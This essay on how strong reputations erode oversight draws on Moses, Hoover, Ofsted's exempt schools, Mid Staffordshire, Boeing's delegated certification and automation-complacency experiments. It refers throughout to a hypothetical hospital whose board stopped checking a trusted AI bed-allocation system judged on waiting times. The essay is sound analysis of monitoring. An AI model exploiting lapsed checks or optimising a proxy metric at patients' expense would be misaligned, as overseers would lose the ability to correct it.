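Carpenter (2001) opens *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* with this story. He calls an agency autonomous when it does what it wants and politicians let it, even though they would prefer something else. In his theory, such an agency has a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else in government can do. It also has ties to many separate groups, so its support doesn't depend on one party, class or region. A politician who refuses it will anger some of his own voters and have no substitute to offer them.

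The hospital board stopped checking its AI system because it had come to trust the system, whereas Cannon never trusted Pinchot but still couldn't stop him.

The Post Office followed the same path more slowly. In the early 1890s Congress resisted paying for mail delivery to farms, citing the department's large deficit. Postal officials reduced the deficit, ran small experiments, and made allies of farmers, newspapers and moral reformers. By 1913 the department was delivering to farms, running savings banks and competing with private parcel companies. It had also become a feared moral police force, with a reputation for protecting families from pornography and gambling. When President Theodore Roosevelt and his party tried to use its policing against their opponents, postal officials refused, so their autonomy protected some citizens even though it threatened others.

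In the Department of Agriculture, the chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, campaigned for twenty years for a law against adulterated food and medicine. More than a hundred organisations eventually backed him, and he and his colleagues wrote the 1906 act themselves. (The agency that enforces its successors is the Food and Drug Administration.)

Carpenter's most useful case is the Interior Department, which failed to win autonomy. The department paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state, and in 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate dry land. It had more money and legal power than Pinchot, but Congress ignored its proposals. About a decade later, after the department had squandered the irrigation money, Congress put its projects under outside review. Carpenter concludes that autonomy "was not captured but earned", and that strong reputations rested on real ability.

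Three departments are too few to show how often this happens, and Congress could still retaliate. In 1907 it barred the president from creating new forest reserves in six western states, and in 1910 President Taft fired Pinchot. But the Department of Agriculture kept the forests and still manages them.

### Robert Moses and the toll money

Robert Moses controlled much of New York State's and New York City's public building from 1924 to 1968, although he lost heavily the one time he ran for governor, in 1934. His biographer, Robert Caro, writes that no mayor or governor seriously challenged Moses in the fields he chose.

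Moses first became famous for parks on Long Island, especially Jones Beach, and for the landscaped roads that led to them. When Fiorello LaGuardia became mayor and wanted him to run the city's parks, Moses insisted on keeping his state jobs, merging the city's five parks departments under him, and controlling three bodies set up to build bridges. He also offered to draft the necessary laws himself. LaGuardia agreed to everything, though nobody could remember anyone holding senior state and city posts at the same time. At his peak Moses held twelve posts.

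The bodies that built the bridges were public authorities. Each authority sold bonds to pay for a bridge, charged tolls until it had repaid them, then gave the bridge to the city and closed down. Caro (1974) explains in *The Power Broker III* how Moses changed this.

The Henry Hudson Bridge opened in December 1936. At ten cents a car, about 1.56 million cars a year would cover the payments on the $3.1 million of bonds for its lower level, and by 1938 more than 10.3 million a year were crossing. At that rate the authority could have repaid the bridge's cost in about ten years instead of forty. The bridge would then have become free, and its success would have ended Moses's control of it.

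He wanted to keep the money. His authorities expected to take in about $4.5 million a year by 1938, enough to support $81 million of new forty-year bonds. Each dollar of annual tolls could raise about eighteen dollars for building, and any new toll bridge would bring in more tolls.

In 1937 Moses drafted an amendment to the law that governed the Triborough Bridge Authority. Section 1 still limited the authority's life to the time it needed to repay its bonds. But many pages later, a new sentence in Section 9 let it issue new bonds to replace old ones, and to raise money for "any other corporate purpose". The authority could now replace its forty-year bonds in the thirty-ninth year and keep doing so indefinitely, so it would never have to pay off its debt and close. Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for LaGuardia and knew most drafting tricks, recalled with some admiration that the sentence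 "looked so innocuous". Caro thinks the legislature would never have passed the amendment if its members had understood it.

The bonds also gave Moses legal protection. He wrote his authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders, and the US Constitution bars states from passing laws that impair contracts, so legislators who tried to reduce those powers could expect a lawsuit. New York law still contains a similar promise to the bondholders of another parkway authority. *Covenants of the state* (New York State Senate, 2014) commits the state not to "limit or alter" that authority's right to run its bridges and collect its revenues.

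Toll money also paid for Moses's engineers, while the city had too few to plan large projects of its own. When federal money became available, Moses had finished drawings ready. A mayor who preferred a different route, or a railway, had nobody to design it and might lose the grant while looking for someone. Politicians also liked Moses's projects because, according to Cohen, opening one in October meant re-election in November.

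Moses openly used people's fear of losing him. He threatened to resign so often that LaGuardia had a pad of resignation forms printed, with blanks for the post and the date. In early 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy, tried to withhold federal money from the Triborough Bridge unless Moses left its board. The public was so angry that Roosevelt gave in.

Moses earned his reputation and his posts mostly through good work. His toll revenue came partly from good work and partly from the growing number of drivers, who had few other ways across the water. But his power was permanent because of how the laws were drafted, and a mediocre builder with the same laws would probably have been almost as hard to remove. Moses's own career supports this. His reputation sank in the 1950s, as his expressways and slum clearance forced many thousands of people out of their homes, yet he stayed in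 power for more than another decade.

Nelson Rockefeller, who became governor in 1959, needed Moses less than his predecessors had. In 1962 Moses offered to resign from his state posts, as he often had before, and Rockefeller accepted. Rockefeller then proposed to merge the Triborough authority into a new state transport agency. Moses agreed in March 1967, apparently expecting an important job, and the bondholders dropped their opposition in February 1968, according to *MTA Bridges & Tunnels*. Chase Manhattan, whose president was the governor's brother David, represented the bondholders. Moses became a consultant with little to do, and surplus tolls began to support subways and buses.

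### The case for Moses

Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974) blamed Moses for much of New York's decline. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2007) collects essays by historians, most of whom see him as less powerful than Caro did. Some also think better of him. The historians point out that he depended on federal money and followed federal priorities. He often trimmed projects to satisfy objectors, and he failed to put a road through Washington Square Park. Other cities were doing much the same. Detroit and New Haven were quicker to bulldoze neighbourhoods, and Newark built more public housing per head.

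Moses built unusually well. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened in 1939, three months early and under budget, and many people thought it the most beautiful suspension bridge in the world. He doesn't seem to have enriched himself, since he left an estate of only $50,000. Jackson argues that New York's recovery after 1975 would have been impossible without Moses's roads, parks and housing.

That last claim is hard to test. Jackson names Boston as a possible second exception to the decline of northern cities, and Boston had no equivalent of Moses, though it did have a forceful redevelopment chief, Edward Logue. The historians' other argument, that Moses mostly built what every American city was building, also weakens the case for leaving him unchecked. If it is right, his freedom from control did less harm than Caro believed, but also less good than Jackson believes.

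Ballon and Jackson concede that Moses thought he was uniquely able to judge the public good. He planned from aerial photographs that showed the whole city but not the people living in it. A tenant in the path of an expressway could have told him what he couldn't see in the photographs, but he had little reason to listen.

### J. Edgar Hoover and the files

J. Edgar Hoover took over what became the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 1924, when he was 29 and the bureau was recovering from corruption scandals. He dismissed unqualified agents, built up a national fingerprint collection and opened a crime laboratory. In *When J. Edgar Hoover Tried to Destroy the Left, Liberals Helped Him*, his biographer Beverly Gage says Hoover made his name with efficiency, professionalism and scientific methods, which made him enormously popular. In a 1965 Gallup poll, 84% of Americans gave the FBI a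 "highly favorable" rating.

Part of this reputation rested on figures that the FBI supplied and outsiders had no practical way to check. In 1960, for example, Hoover told Congress that the bureau's informants had led to more than 1,800 arrests in a single year.

Hoover formally reported to the attorney general, who runs the Justice Department. Nicholas Katzenbach, who held that post in 1965 and 1966, described how little control it gave him in *Testimony of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach*, delivered to Frank Church's Senate committee in 1975. He said that he had the formal power to fire Hoover, but that no attorney general could have expected to win a fight with him without overwhelming proof of wrongdoing. Any such proof would have been in the FBI's files. The Justice Department also couldn't do its work without the FBI, so a quarrel with Hoover would have damaged the attorney general's own record.

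Hoover also had it both ways, as Katzenbach described it. The attorney general defended the FBI against critics because it was part of his department, but Hoover's popularity protected him when the attorney general wanted more control. Hoover could say, with some justification, that his control of the bureau kept politicians from using it against their enemies, so even a well-meant attempt to supervise him could look like interference.

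Hoover kept his most sensitive papers out of the FBI's central records, where Congress or the Justice Department might have found them. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) describes a private office file of 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. It held derogatory information on prominent people, including Eleanor Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy, and records of illegal break-ins. Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a second file after he died in 1972. She said it was purely personal, but Hoover had moved eight folders on official business out of it the year before. Even the memos that reached the attorney general could mislead him, because some of them called a hidden microphone a "highly reliable informant".

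Hoover's biographer, Beverly Gage, told NPR in *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022) that presidents, members of Congress and much of the public understood a good deal of what he was doing and approved of it. The Washington Times (2022), in a review that disagrees with her, quotes her view that nobody could have lasted 48 years without support from above and below. Many people believe that Hoover kept his job by blackmail, and Gage accepts that he was skilled at intimidation. President Nixon considered forcing him out in 1971 but worried, on tape, that Hoover would "pull down the temple" and Nixon with it.

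The Church Committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), supports her on this point. It records that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted, and sometimes encouraged, government agencies to gather political intelligence for it. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check on his critics and received its reports on the 1964 Democratic convention. That year, he also exempted Hoover from the rule that federal employees retire at 70. Hoover performed well for the presidents, but the public would not have wanted some of what he did for them.

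The Church Committee also found that the FBI had opened at least 130,000 letters between 1940 and 1966. Under a programme called COINTELPRO, agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he understood as telling him to kill himself. The surveillance produced little. The FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives from 1960 to 1974, but the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the main laws meant to justify them.

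Hoover earned his reputation by catching criminals, and people extended it to his secret political work, much as they extended Greenspan's reputation to financial regulation. Katzenbach admitted that he had respected the bureau's integrity and that the possibility of sustained misconduct had never occurred to him. Hoover's reputation discouraged people from looking, and secrecy, which owed little to his performance, kept them from learning anything that would have changed their minds.

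Burglars broke the secrecy in March 1971, when they stole papers from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. Congress didn't investigate properly until 1975, three years after Hoover's death. Katzenbach thought such an investigation had been politically impossible while Hoover ran the bureau. By 1975, the share of Americans who rated the FBI highly had fallen to 37%.

### Ten years for each director

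In 1968 Congress required the Senate to confirm future FBI directors, and in 1976 it limited each of them to a single ten-year term. Kent, Hennessey and Kahn (2017), in *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?*, show that Congress wanted to guard against both another Hoover and another Nixon, whose acting FBI director had given the White House daily briefings on the Watergate investigation. Ten years is longer than any president can expect to serve, and a director who can't be reappointed has less reason to please one. But Congress thought it would be unconstitutional to stop a president from firing a director, so it relied on the Senate to resist confirming a replacement if the president had no good reason for the firing.

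The upper limit on the FBI director's term was first seriously tested in 2011, when President Obama asked Congress to give Robert Mueller two more years. Mueller had run the FBI since the week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Obama said he had "set the gold standard" (White House, *President Obama Proposes Extending Term for FBI Director Robert Mueller*, 2011). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the longer one person runs such an agency, the harder it becomes for overseers to keep effective control. Senator Charles Grassley told The Washington Times (2011) that the request could set a risky precedent, but said there was no question about Mueller's ability.

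Congress agreed to waive the limit for exactly the kind of director the limit was meant to remove, one so good that nobody wanted him to leave. But the waiver was hard to get and hard to extend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014), an early version would have extended the term automatically, but Senator Tom Coburn held out for a new nomination and vote. The Senate confirmed Mueller 100–0, and he left in September 2013, when the two years were up. Hoover had stayed because no president was willing to act against him, whereas keeping Mueller required the president and both houses of Congress to act publicly and by a deadline.

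The protection against presidents has worked less well. President Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term, while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years left, after Trump said he would replace him.

A term limit also doesn't restrict what a director does while in office. The campaign against King lasted less than five years. William Ruckelshaus, who briefly ran the FBI in 1973, told the Church Committee that eight or nine years was long enough for a director, but he also wanted a strong congressional committee to review the bureau's investigative techniques before it used them. Both houses set up permanent intelligence committees soon afterwards.

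### What the new checks cost

New York and the federal government also responded to builders like Moses by requiring environmental studies and public hearings for large projects from about 1970, and opponents could challenge the projects in court. The best-known New York project to be stopped was Westway, a plan to put a highway underground along the Hudson River and build a park on top. It was abandoned in 1985 after fourteen years of argument and lawsuits, the last of them largely about the project's effects on striped bass. Ballon and Jackson date the recovery of Moses's reputation from about this time, as New Yorkers began to fear that their city could no longer build anything ambitious.

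Marc Dunkelman makes a broader version of this argument in *Why Nothing Works* (2025). He describes two impulses in American progressive politics: to give officials enough power to do big things, and to protect people from powerful officials. He argues that after Moses and the Vietnam War, the second impulse became so dominant that government can hardly build housing, railways or power lines even when most people want them. He wants people to have a voice in a decision without each of them being able to block it, but he doesn't want another Moses.

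The historian Thomas Bender disagrees about the remedy. In *Power Broken*, a review of Ballon and Jackson's book, he argues that great cities need more input from citizens. Westway could support either side, since New York spent much of the federal money on public transport instead and later got a riverside park anyway. But the general complaint is hard to dismiss. Families who lose their homes to a road know whom to blame, while most people who would have lived in unbuilt housing don't know they have lost anything, so politicians hear far more from the families.

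Many of the new checks also made it easier to stop a particular road, whoever was building it, but the problem with Moses was that voters and their representatives couldn't remove him, cut off his money or get a second opinion from engineers who didn't work for him. In Britain, ministers can hardly ever block a single interest-rate decision by the central bank, but they can change its target and choose its next governor. Under similar rules, a builder could finish a bridge quickly and still lose the job when his term ended.

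## What happened when good performers were excused from inspection

The histories of Robert Moses, J. Edgar Hoover, Alan Greenspan, William Halsted and Harold Shipman can explain how a reputation weakens the checks on a person, but not how often that does harm. Moses and Hoover have long biographies because of how their careers turned out, and the other three are famous for similar reasons. Writers have much less reason to study a competent highways chief who worked unsupervised for thirty years, built good roads and retired. If politicians stopped checking 1,000 successful officials and 20 of them went on to do serious harm, someone who read only those 20 biographies would think that unchecked success always ends badly, when it did so 2% of the time.

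Policies that reduced scrutiny for a whole group of good performers are better evidence, because researchers can count the outcomes for every member of the group, including those where nothing notable happened. England tried such a policy with its schools.

### England's outstanding schools

Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, inspects a school by sending inspectors in for a day or two. Until September 2024, it gave each school one of four overall grades after a full inspection: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2012 the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), ministers wanted to reduce the burden on these schools and give them more freedom. Inspectors were also becoming scarcer. Ofsted's spending fell by 40% in real terms between 2005-06 and 2015-16, according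 to the National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018), and the government wanted to use the remaining money on weak schools. Applying Aghion and Tirole's formula would have led to much the same policy.

Ofsted still monitored the exempt schools remotely. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2019* (2019) describes a risk assessment three times a year, based on each school's latest performance data, and a desk review by a senior inspector. Inspectors could visit if the figures looked bad, someone complained, or the school had changed substantially, for example by adding an age group.

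At the start, 3,900 schools were exempt. Over the next eight years, about 1,900 lost the top grade, usually after the risk assessment prompted a visit, while 1,400 kept it without seeing an inspector. The government ended the exemption in November 2020. When normal inspections resumed after the pandemic, in September 2021, Ofsted began with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection.

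In the 2021/22 school year, Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, gave full inspections to 371 schools that had been exempt because they were rated outstanding. On average, their last full inspection had been more than 13 years earlier. Only 17% kept the outstanding grade, while 62% dropped to good and 21% fell below good.

The risk assessment had passed these schools many times. Between September 2018 and March 2019, Ofsted inspected 305 exempt schools, mostly because something looked wrong, and 16% stayed outstanding. The two groups did about equally badly, differing by one percentage point. The comparison is rough because Ofsted raised its standard between the two sets of inspections, but a good risk assessment should separate the groups by more than that.

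There were earlier signs that a steep decline didn't reliably bring an earlier inspection. In *School inspection in England*, Hutchinson (2016) looked at schools where pupils' progress had fallen by the equivalent of at least 15 places a year in a ranking of 100 schools. Good and outstanding schools with this decline waited about as long for their next inspection as others did. When inspectors did visit, they still gave the top grade to a third of the 64 outstanding primary schools that had declined this steeply, and were barely more likely to downgrade them than other outstanding primaries.

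Some schools had earned the exemption on very little evidence. Tes' *Hit the ground running and avoid inspection for ever* found 38 schools rated outstanding with no exam results, 25 of which had only two year groups when they were inspected. One was Dixons Trinity Academy in Bradford, which opened in September 2012 for 11-year-olds. Inspectors visited in January 2014, and the school then expected to grow to about 720 pupils, aged up to 18, without another routine visit. It may well have deserved its grade, but the exemption would still apply when it was preparing 18-year-olds for university, which inspectors had not seen it do.

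The exemption also affected the inspectors. The National Audit Office pointed out that inspectors were seeing fewer outstanding schools and so had less to compare other schools with. This is a mild version of what happened in the hospital when the nurses retired.

Less frequent inspection affected the national figures too. When the National Audit Office criticised the gaps between inspections, the schools minister replied that 1.9 million more pupils were in good or outstanding schools than in 2010, according to the Department for Education's *NAO report on Ofsted* (2018). Such figures use each school's latest grade, however old it is. As Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) later explained, inspecting strong schools less often gave weak schools more chances to move up than strong schools had to move down. Some of the improvement that ministers cited to defend light inspection may therefore have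 resulted from inspecting strong schools less often.

### Had the schools got worse?

Amanda Spielman, who ran Ofsted at the time, concluded from the results that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better" (Tes, *Ofsted*, 2022). She is probably right, but a school could have lost its grade in 2021/22 without getting any worse.

In 2019, Ofsted introduced a new framework that set a higher bar for the outstanding grade and put more weight on the curriculum. For about a fifth of the exempt schools, the last inspection had been a lighter kind that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. Schools were also still dealing with the effects of the pandemic.

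Luck matters as well, because an inspection is a short visit and inspectors make mistakes. Suppose 15% of schools really are outstanding, and inspectors recognise 80% of these but also give the top grade to 8% of the rest. Out of 1,000 schools, 120 deserve the grade they get and 68 are lucky. If inspectors return the next year and nothing has changed, they will give the grade to 96 of the 120 and about 5 of the 68. Only 54% will keep it, although no school has declined. (These numbers are invented, but any policy that rewards the top scorers on an imperfect test will reward some lucky ones.)

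Ofsted had no comparison group. If it had kept inspecting a random half of the outstanding schools, it could have compared the two halves in 2021. The nearest substitute comes from shorter visits to outstanding schools in 2023/24. After those visits, inspectors doubted the grade at 38% of formerly exempt schools and 26% of the others. But the exemption had never covered nurseries or special schools, so the two groups contain different kinds of school.

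Results improved a great deal in later years. The table uses Ofsted's figures for all previously outstanding schools that had a full inspection.

| School year | Schools inspected | Kept outstanding | Fell below good | Good schools raised to outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 419 | 16% | 22% | 4% |
| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 6% | 9% |

Among formerly exempt schools alone, 17% kept the top grade in the first year and 20% in the second, according to Ofsted's *Main findings*. In the third year, 40% kept it, according to Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* Over all three years, the share was 30%, which summarises the policy more fairly than the 17% that made the headlines.

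Part of the rise probably comes from the order of the visits, since the schools visited last had usually gone a shorter time without an inspection. But inspectors were also promoting more good schools, as the last column shows, so they may have become more generous. Whittaker quotes a former senior inspector who had "little doubt" that the death of Ruth Perry played a part. Perry was the head of a primary school in Reading that inspectors downgraded from the top grade to the bottom at its first inspection in 13 years. She killed herself in January 2023, and a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

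Exam results provide a check on inspection grades that doesn't depend on the inspectors' mood. FFT Education Datalab looked at the 104 formerly outstanding secondary schools that had full inspections in 2021/22. Inspectors had no recent exam results to go on because the government had cancelled exams in 2020 and 2021. The 2022 results, published later, fitted the new grades fairly well. Nearly all the schools that had stayed outstanding scored at least 0.5 on Progress 8, meaning their pupils did at least half a grade better per subject, on average, than pupils elsewhere with similar starting points. The inspectors had apparently detected real differences between the schools.

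The same analysis complicates the idea that schools simply get worse when nobody inspects them. Almost half of these secondary schools had gone at least 14 years between inspections, and those with the long gaps were more likely than the others to stay outstanding and tended to have better exam results. This is likely because the risk assessment had already picked out many schools with falling results, so the schools left uninspected longest were those whose results had held up.

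The exemption therefore can't show how fast a good school declines without inspection. The strongest evidence that something went wrong is the 21% that fell below good. A higher bar for outstanding might explain a drop to good, but it can't explain a drop of two grades, and luck seldom would. Most of these schools had probably changed heads and governors since about 2008, and many had joined a chain of schools. They had kept the grade after the people who earned it had left. A hospital would be in much the same position if its supplier replaced the model behind its bed system without announcing it.

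### A hospital that met its targets

Ofsted's inspectors observed classes before grading schools, whereas Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, gained its autonomy mainly on the basis of its accounts and paperwork.

From 2004, hospitals that could show they had sound finances and management could become foundation trusts. They answered to a regulator called Monitor instead of the health secretary, and could keep their surpluses and borrow to invest. Monitor gave Mid Staffordshire this status on 1 February 2008, as it records in *The Case for Appointing a Trust Special Administrator*. Weeks later a different regulator, the Healthcare Commission, began investigating the trust because so many of its emergency patients were dying.

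The commission found a serious shortage of staff, poor training and bad management. Death rates had been high since 2003. According to the trade magazine HSJ, the commission concluded that the trust had "lost sight of its real priorities" in its drive for foundation status, and had cut staffing that was already low. The trust had needed to save £10 million in 2006-07 and removed more than 150 posts. The savings damaged care but improved the accounts. Monitor examined the accounts closely and left oversight of care largely to others.

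The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013. He described patients left in soiled sheets and others who couldn't reach their food or water. Receptionists with no medical training had decided which emergency patients were urgent. He blamed a board that put waiting-time targets, balanced books and foundation status ahead of acceptable care. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, told him that senior colleagues in the emergency department had nurses falsify records so that patients appeared to have left within the national four-hour limit.

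A four-hour target is sensible, and a well-run department will usually meet it. But a department can also meet it by moving patients to a ward before anyone has treated them properly, or by recording the wrong time. As the trust's freedom came to depend more on the number, the number became less informative about patients. The imaginary hospital's board has created the same problem by judging its AI system on waiting times.

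Mid Staffordshire did have a warning in its death rate. In 2007 a company called Dr Foster published death rates for English hospitals, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the trust's was 27% higher than expected. Managers blamed the way clerks had coded the data. Newspapers later used such figures to claim hundreds of avoidable deaths, which Francis thought was a misuse of them. Relatives who had watched patients suffer, led by Julie Bailey, whose mother died there in 2007, did more than the regulators to get a public inquiry.

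Taking the autonomy back was complicated. In 2010 Francis recommended that the health secretary consider asking Monitor to withdraw it. But he also noted that a change of status could distract managers from fixing urgent problems, and that losing its flexibility could slow the trust down (Russell, 2010). Monitor put the trust into special administration in 2013, and other trusts took over its hospitals the following year.

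Mid Staffordshire is a famous case that ended badly. William Moyes, Monitor's executive chairman, insisted in Monitor's *Mid Staffs* that the great majority of foundation trusts were well run and gave safe care. There were more than a hundred by then, so a fairer test is how they did as a group. *Autonomy and performance in the public sector* (Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard, 2018) compared changes in finances, quality of care and staff satisfaction at hospitals that gained foundation status with changes at other hospitals over the same period. It found little evidence that the status made a difference in most of these areas. On average, autonomy for good performers seems to have caused neither the harm that Mid Staffordshire suggests nor the benefits that ministers had promised.

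England is again offering more freedom to trusts that perform well, under a ten-year health plan that the government published in July 2025. The plan aims for every trust to reach foundation status by 2035. Since September 2025 the government has published league tables of trusts, based on measures such as waiting times, patient safety and finances. Under the first version of the rules, a trust in deficit couldn't be placed in the top two groups. There are good reasons to want hospitals to balance their books, but the rule gives managers a motive to do what Mid Staffordshire did, so patients' safety depends heavily on whether somebody checks the wards of a trust that has just become solvent.

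### Boeing and its regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft makers do part of its work for decades. It now authorises a unit of Boeing employees to certify aircraft on its behalf, and it couldn't easily manage without them. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

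Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025).

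The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated about a third of the plane's certification plans to Boeing's unit at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. Meanwhile Boeing had made the software more powerful, a change FAA engineers didn't fully understand. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide what training airlines must give. This fits Aghion and Tirole's result about competent agents with aims of their own, since Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training and knew far more about the plane than the FAA did.

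Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the individual company employees who act for it, and managers who pressure them can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. Before delegating approval of critical design features, the FAA must also examine the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

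The FAA had already taken back a different task from Boeing, issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. The FAA had been certifying every new MAX itself for more than four years by then, but this didn't prevent the accident because the bolts are hidden from view by the time a plane reaches the final check.

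After the blowout, the FAA put inspectors on site and capped production, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. In September 2025 it returned part of the certificate work for 737s and 787s to Boeing. The two would issue certificates in alternate weeks, which would free some FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). In eight months of data, production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks, and the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July.

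This trial provides the comparison that the school exemption lacked, but everyone at Boeing knew who was issuing certificates each week, and eight months is a short time to look for rare failures. The trial also tested only the last step of production. Airways notes that the decision doesn't let Boeing certify the design of either plane again. The two crashes resulted from a design problem, so a good record in issuing certificates would be a poor reason to give Boeing more authority over designs.

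### Inspecting at random

None of these cases isolates the effect of inspection, because in each one somebody chose whom to inspect. Inspectors usually go to workplaces where people have been hurt, so inspected firms tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspection look useless or even harmful. But injuries also tend to fall after a very bad year, whether or not anyone visits. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a short case for running more experiments on workplace inspections, warns that statistical adjustment for such differences can still give highly inaccurate results.

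California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of firms in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Blanding (2012), in *OSHA Inspections*, reported that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the researchers had found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firms' survival.

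With 409 pairs, the study could have missed a small effect on jobs. The firms were also in dangerous industries and hadn't earned any special trust, so the results don't show what would happen at the safest tenth of them. But nobody had picked these firms because they looked bad, and inspection still reduced injuries. Inspecting only where the figures look worrying will miss some of that benefit.

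### When to inspect less

Good performers may still need less inspection than others. Most of the schools that lost the top grade in the three years after the exemption ended were still rated good. Inspections take up teachers' time and can do real harm, and their benefits are uncertain. In the National Audit Office's survey, 44% of headteachers said their latest inspection had led to improvements and 28% said it hadn't. Ofsted didn't know whether its inspections were raising standards.

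Less frequent inspection makes most sense where decline is slow and visible from outside, and where mistakes are easy to correct. Exam scores partly meet these conditions, since they come from outside the school and arrive every year. But they are little evidence of whether a school keeps its pupils safe. Safety was the problem at Perry's school, where inspectors judged the teaching good. An organisation that wants to inspect less therefore needs another way to find out what its figures don't measure.

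Ofsted could have tested its risk assessment quite cheaply by inspecting a random sample of exempt schools each year. The average school inspection cost about £7,200 in 2017-18, according to the National Audit Office, so inspecting 100 exempt schools a year would have cost about £720,000, less than 2% of what Ofsted spent on inspecting state schools. If a fifth of the exempt schools were below good, a sample of 100 would probably have given an estimate between 12% and 28%. Ministers would have known within a year or two whether the risk assessment worked, and could have kept the exemption if it did.

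A lottery would also have been easier on the schools than what happened. After 13 years without a visit, a head faced inspectors who used an unfamiliar framework and whose verdict could end a career. With 100 visits a year among 3,400 schools, each school would have had about a 3% chance of inspection each year. Good schools would have been left mostly alone, but no school could have ruled out a visit on the strength of good exam results.

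## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

A random school inspection is useful only if the inspector notices what is wrong. The nurses who reviewed the hospital's bed allocations had a similar job, but the AI system made almost no mistakes for them to find. Psychologists have studied people who supervise reliable machines since machines began to fly airliners and run factories, and researchers have recently repeated these studies with language models.

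### The operator's leftovers

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how plant designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than routinely running the process by hand, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator is also less practiced. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice keeps overshooting. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and may not know whether a reading is swinging because of the fault or because of their own corrections. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their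 operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, even an attentive supervisor has no good way to tell which decisions to accept.

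She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Her paper was a short essay that drew on other people's studies. Another ten years passed before anyone measured how badly people watch a machine they have come to rely on.

### Two hours with a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. If the system missed a fault, the volunteer had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

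Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some volunteers, the system always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Volunteers whose system varied caught about 82% of the faults it missed, while those whose system was constant caught about 33%. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes.

The experiment suggests that people stop watching a machine because it behaves consistently, not necessarily because it is good. In an earlier report on the first 24 volunteers, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) found no significant difference between the two constant groups. People neglected a system that missed seven faults in every block about as much as one that missed two. Because the system always behaved the same way, they may have formed a fixed opinion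 of it early on.

The other 16 volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the faults the system missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Automation complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do. A person with three tasks neglects the one that a machine is already doing, which is often sensible. But few organisations will pay somebody just to watch a machine that works.

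Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This bias affects teams as well as individuals.

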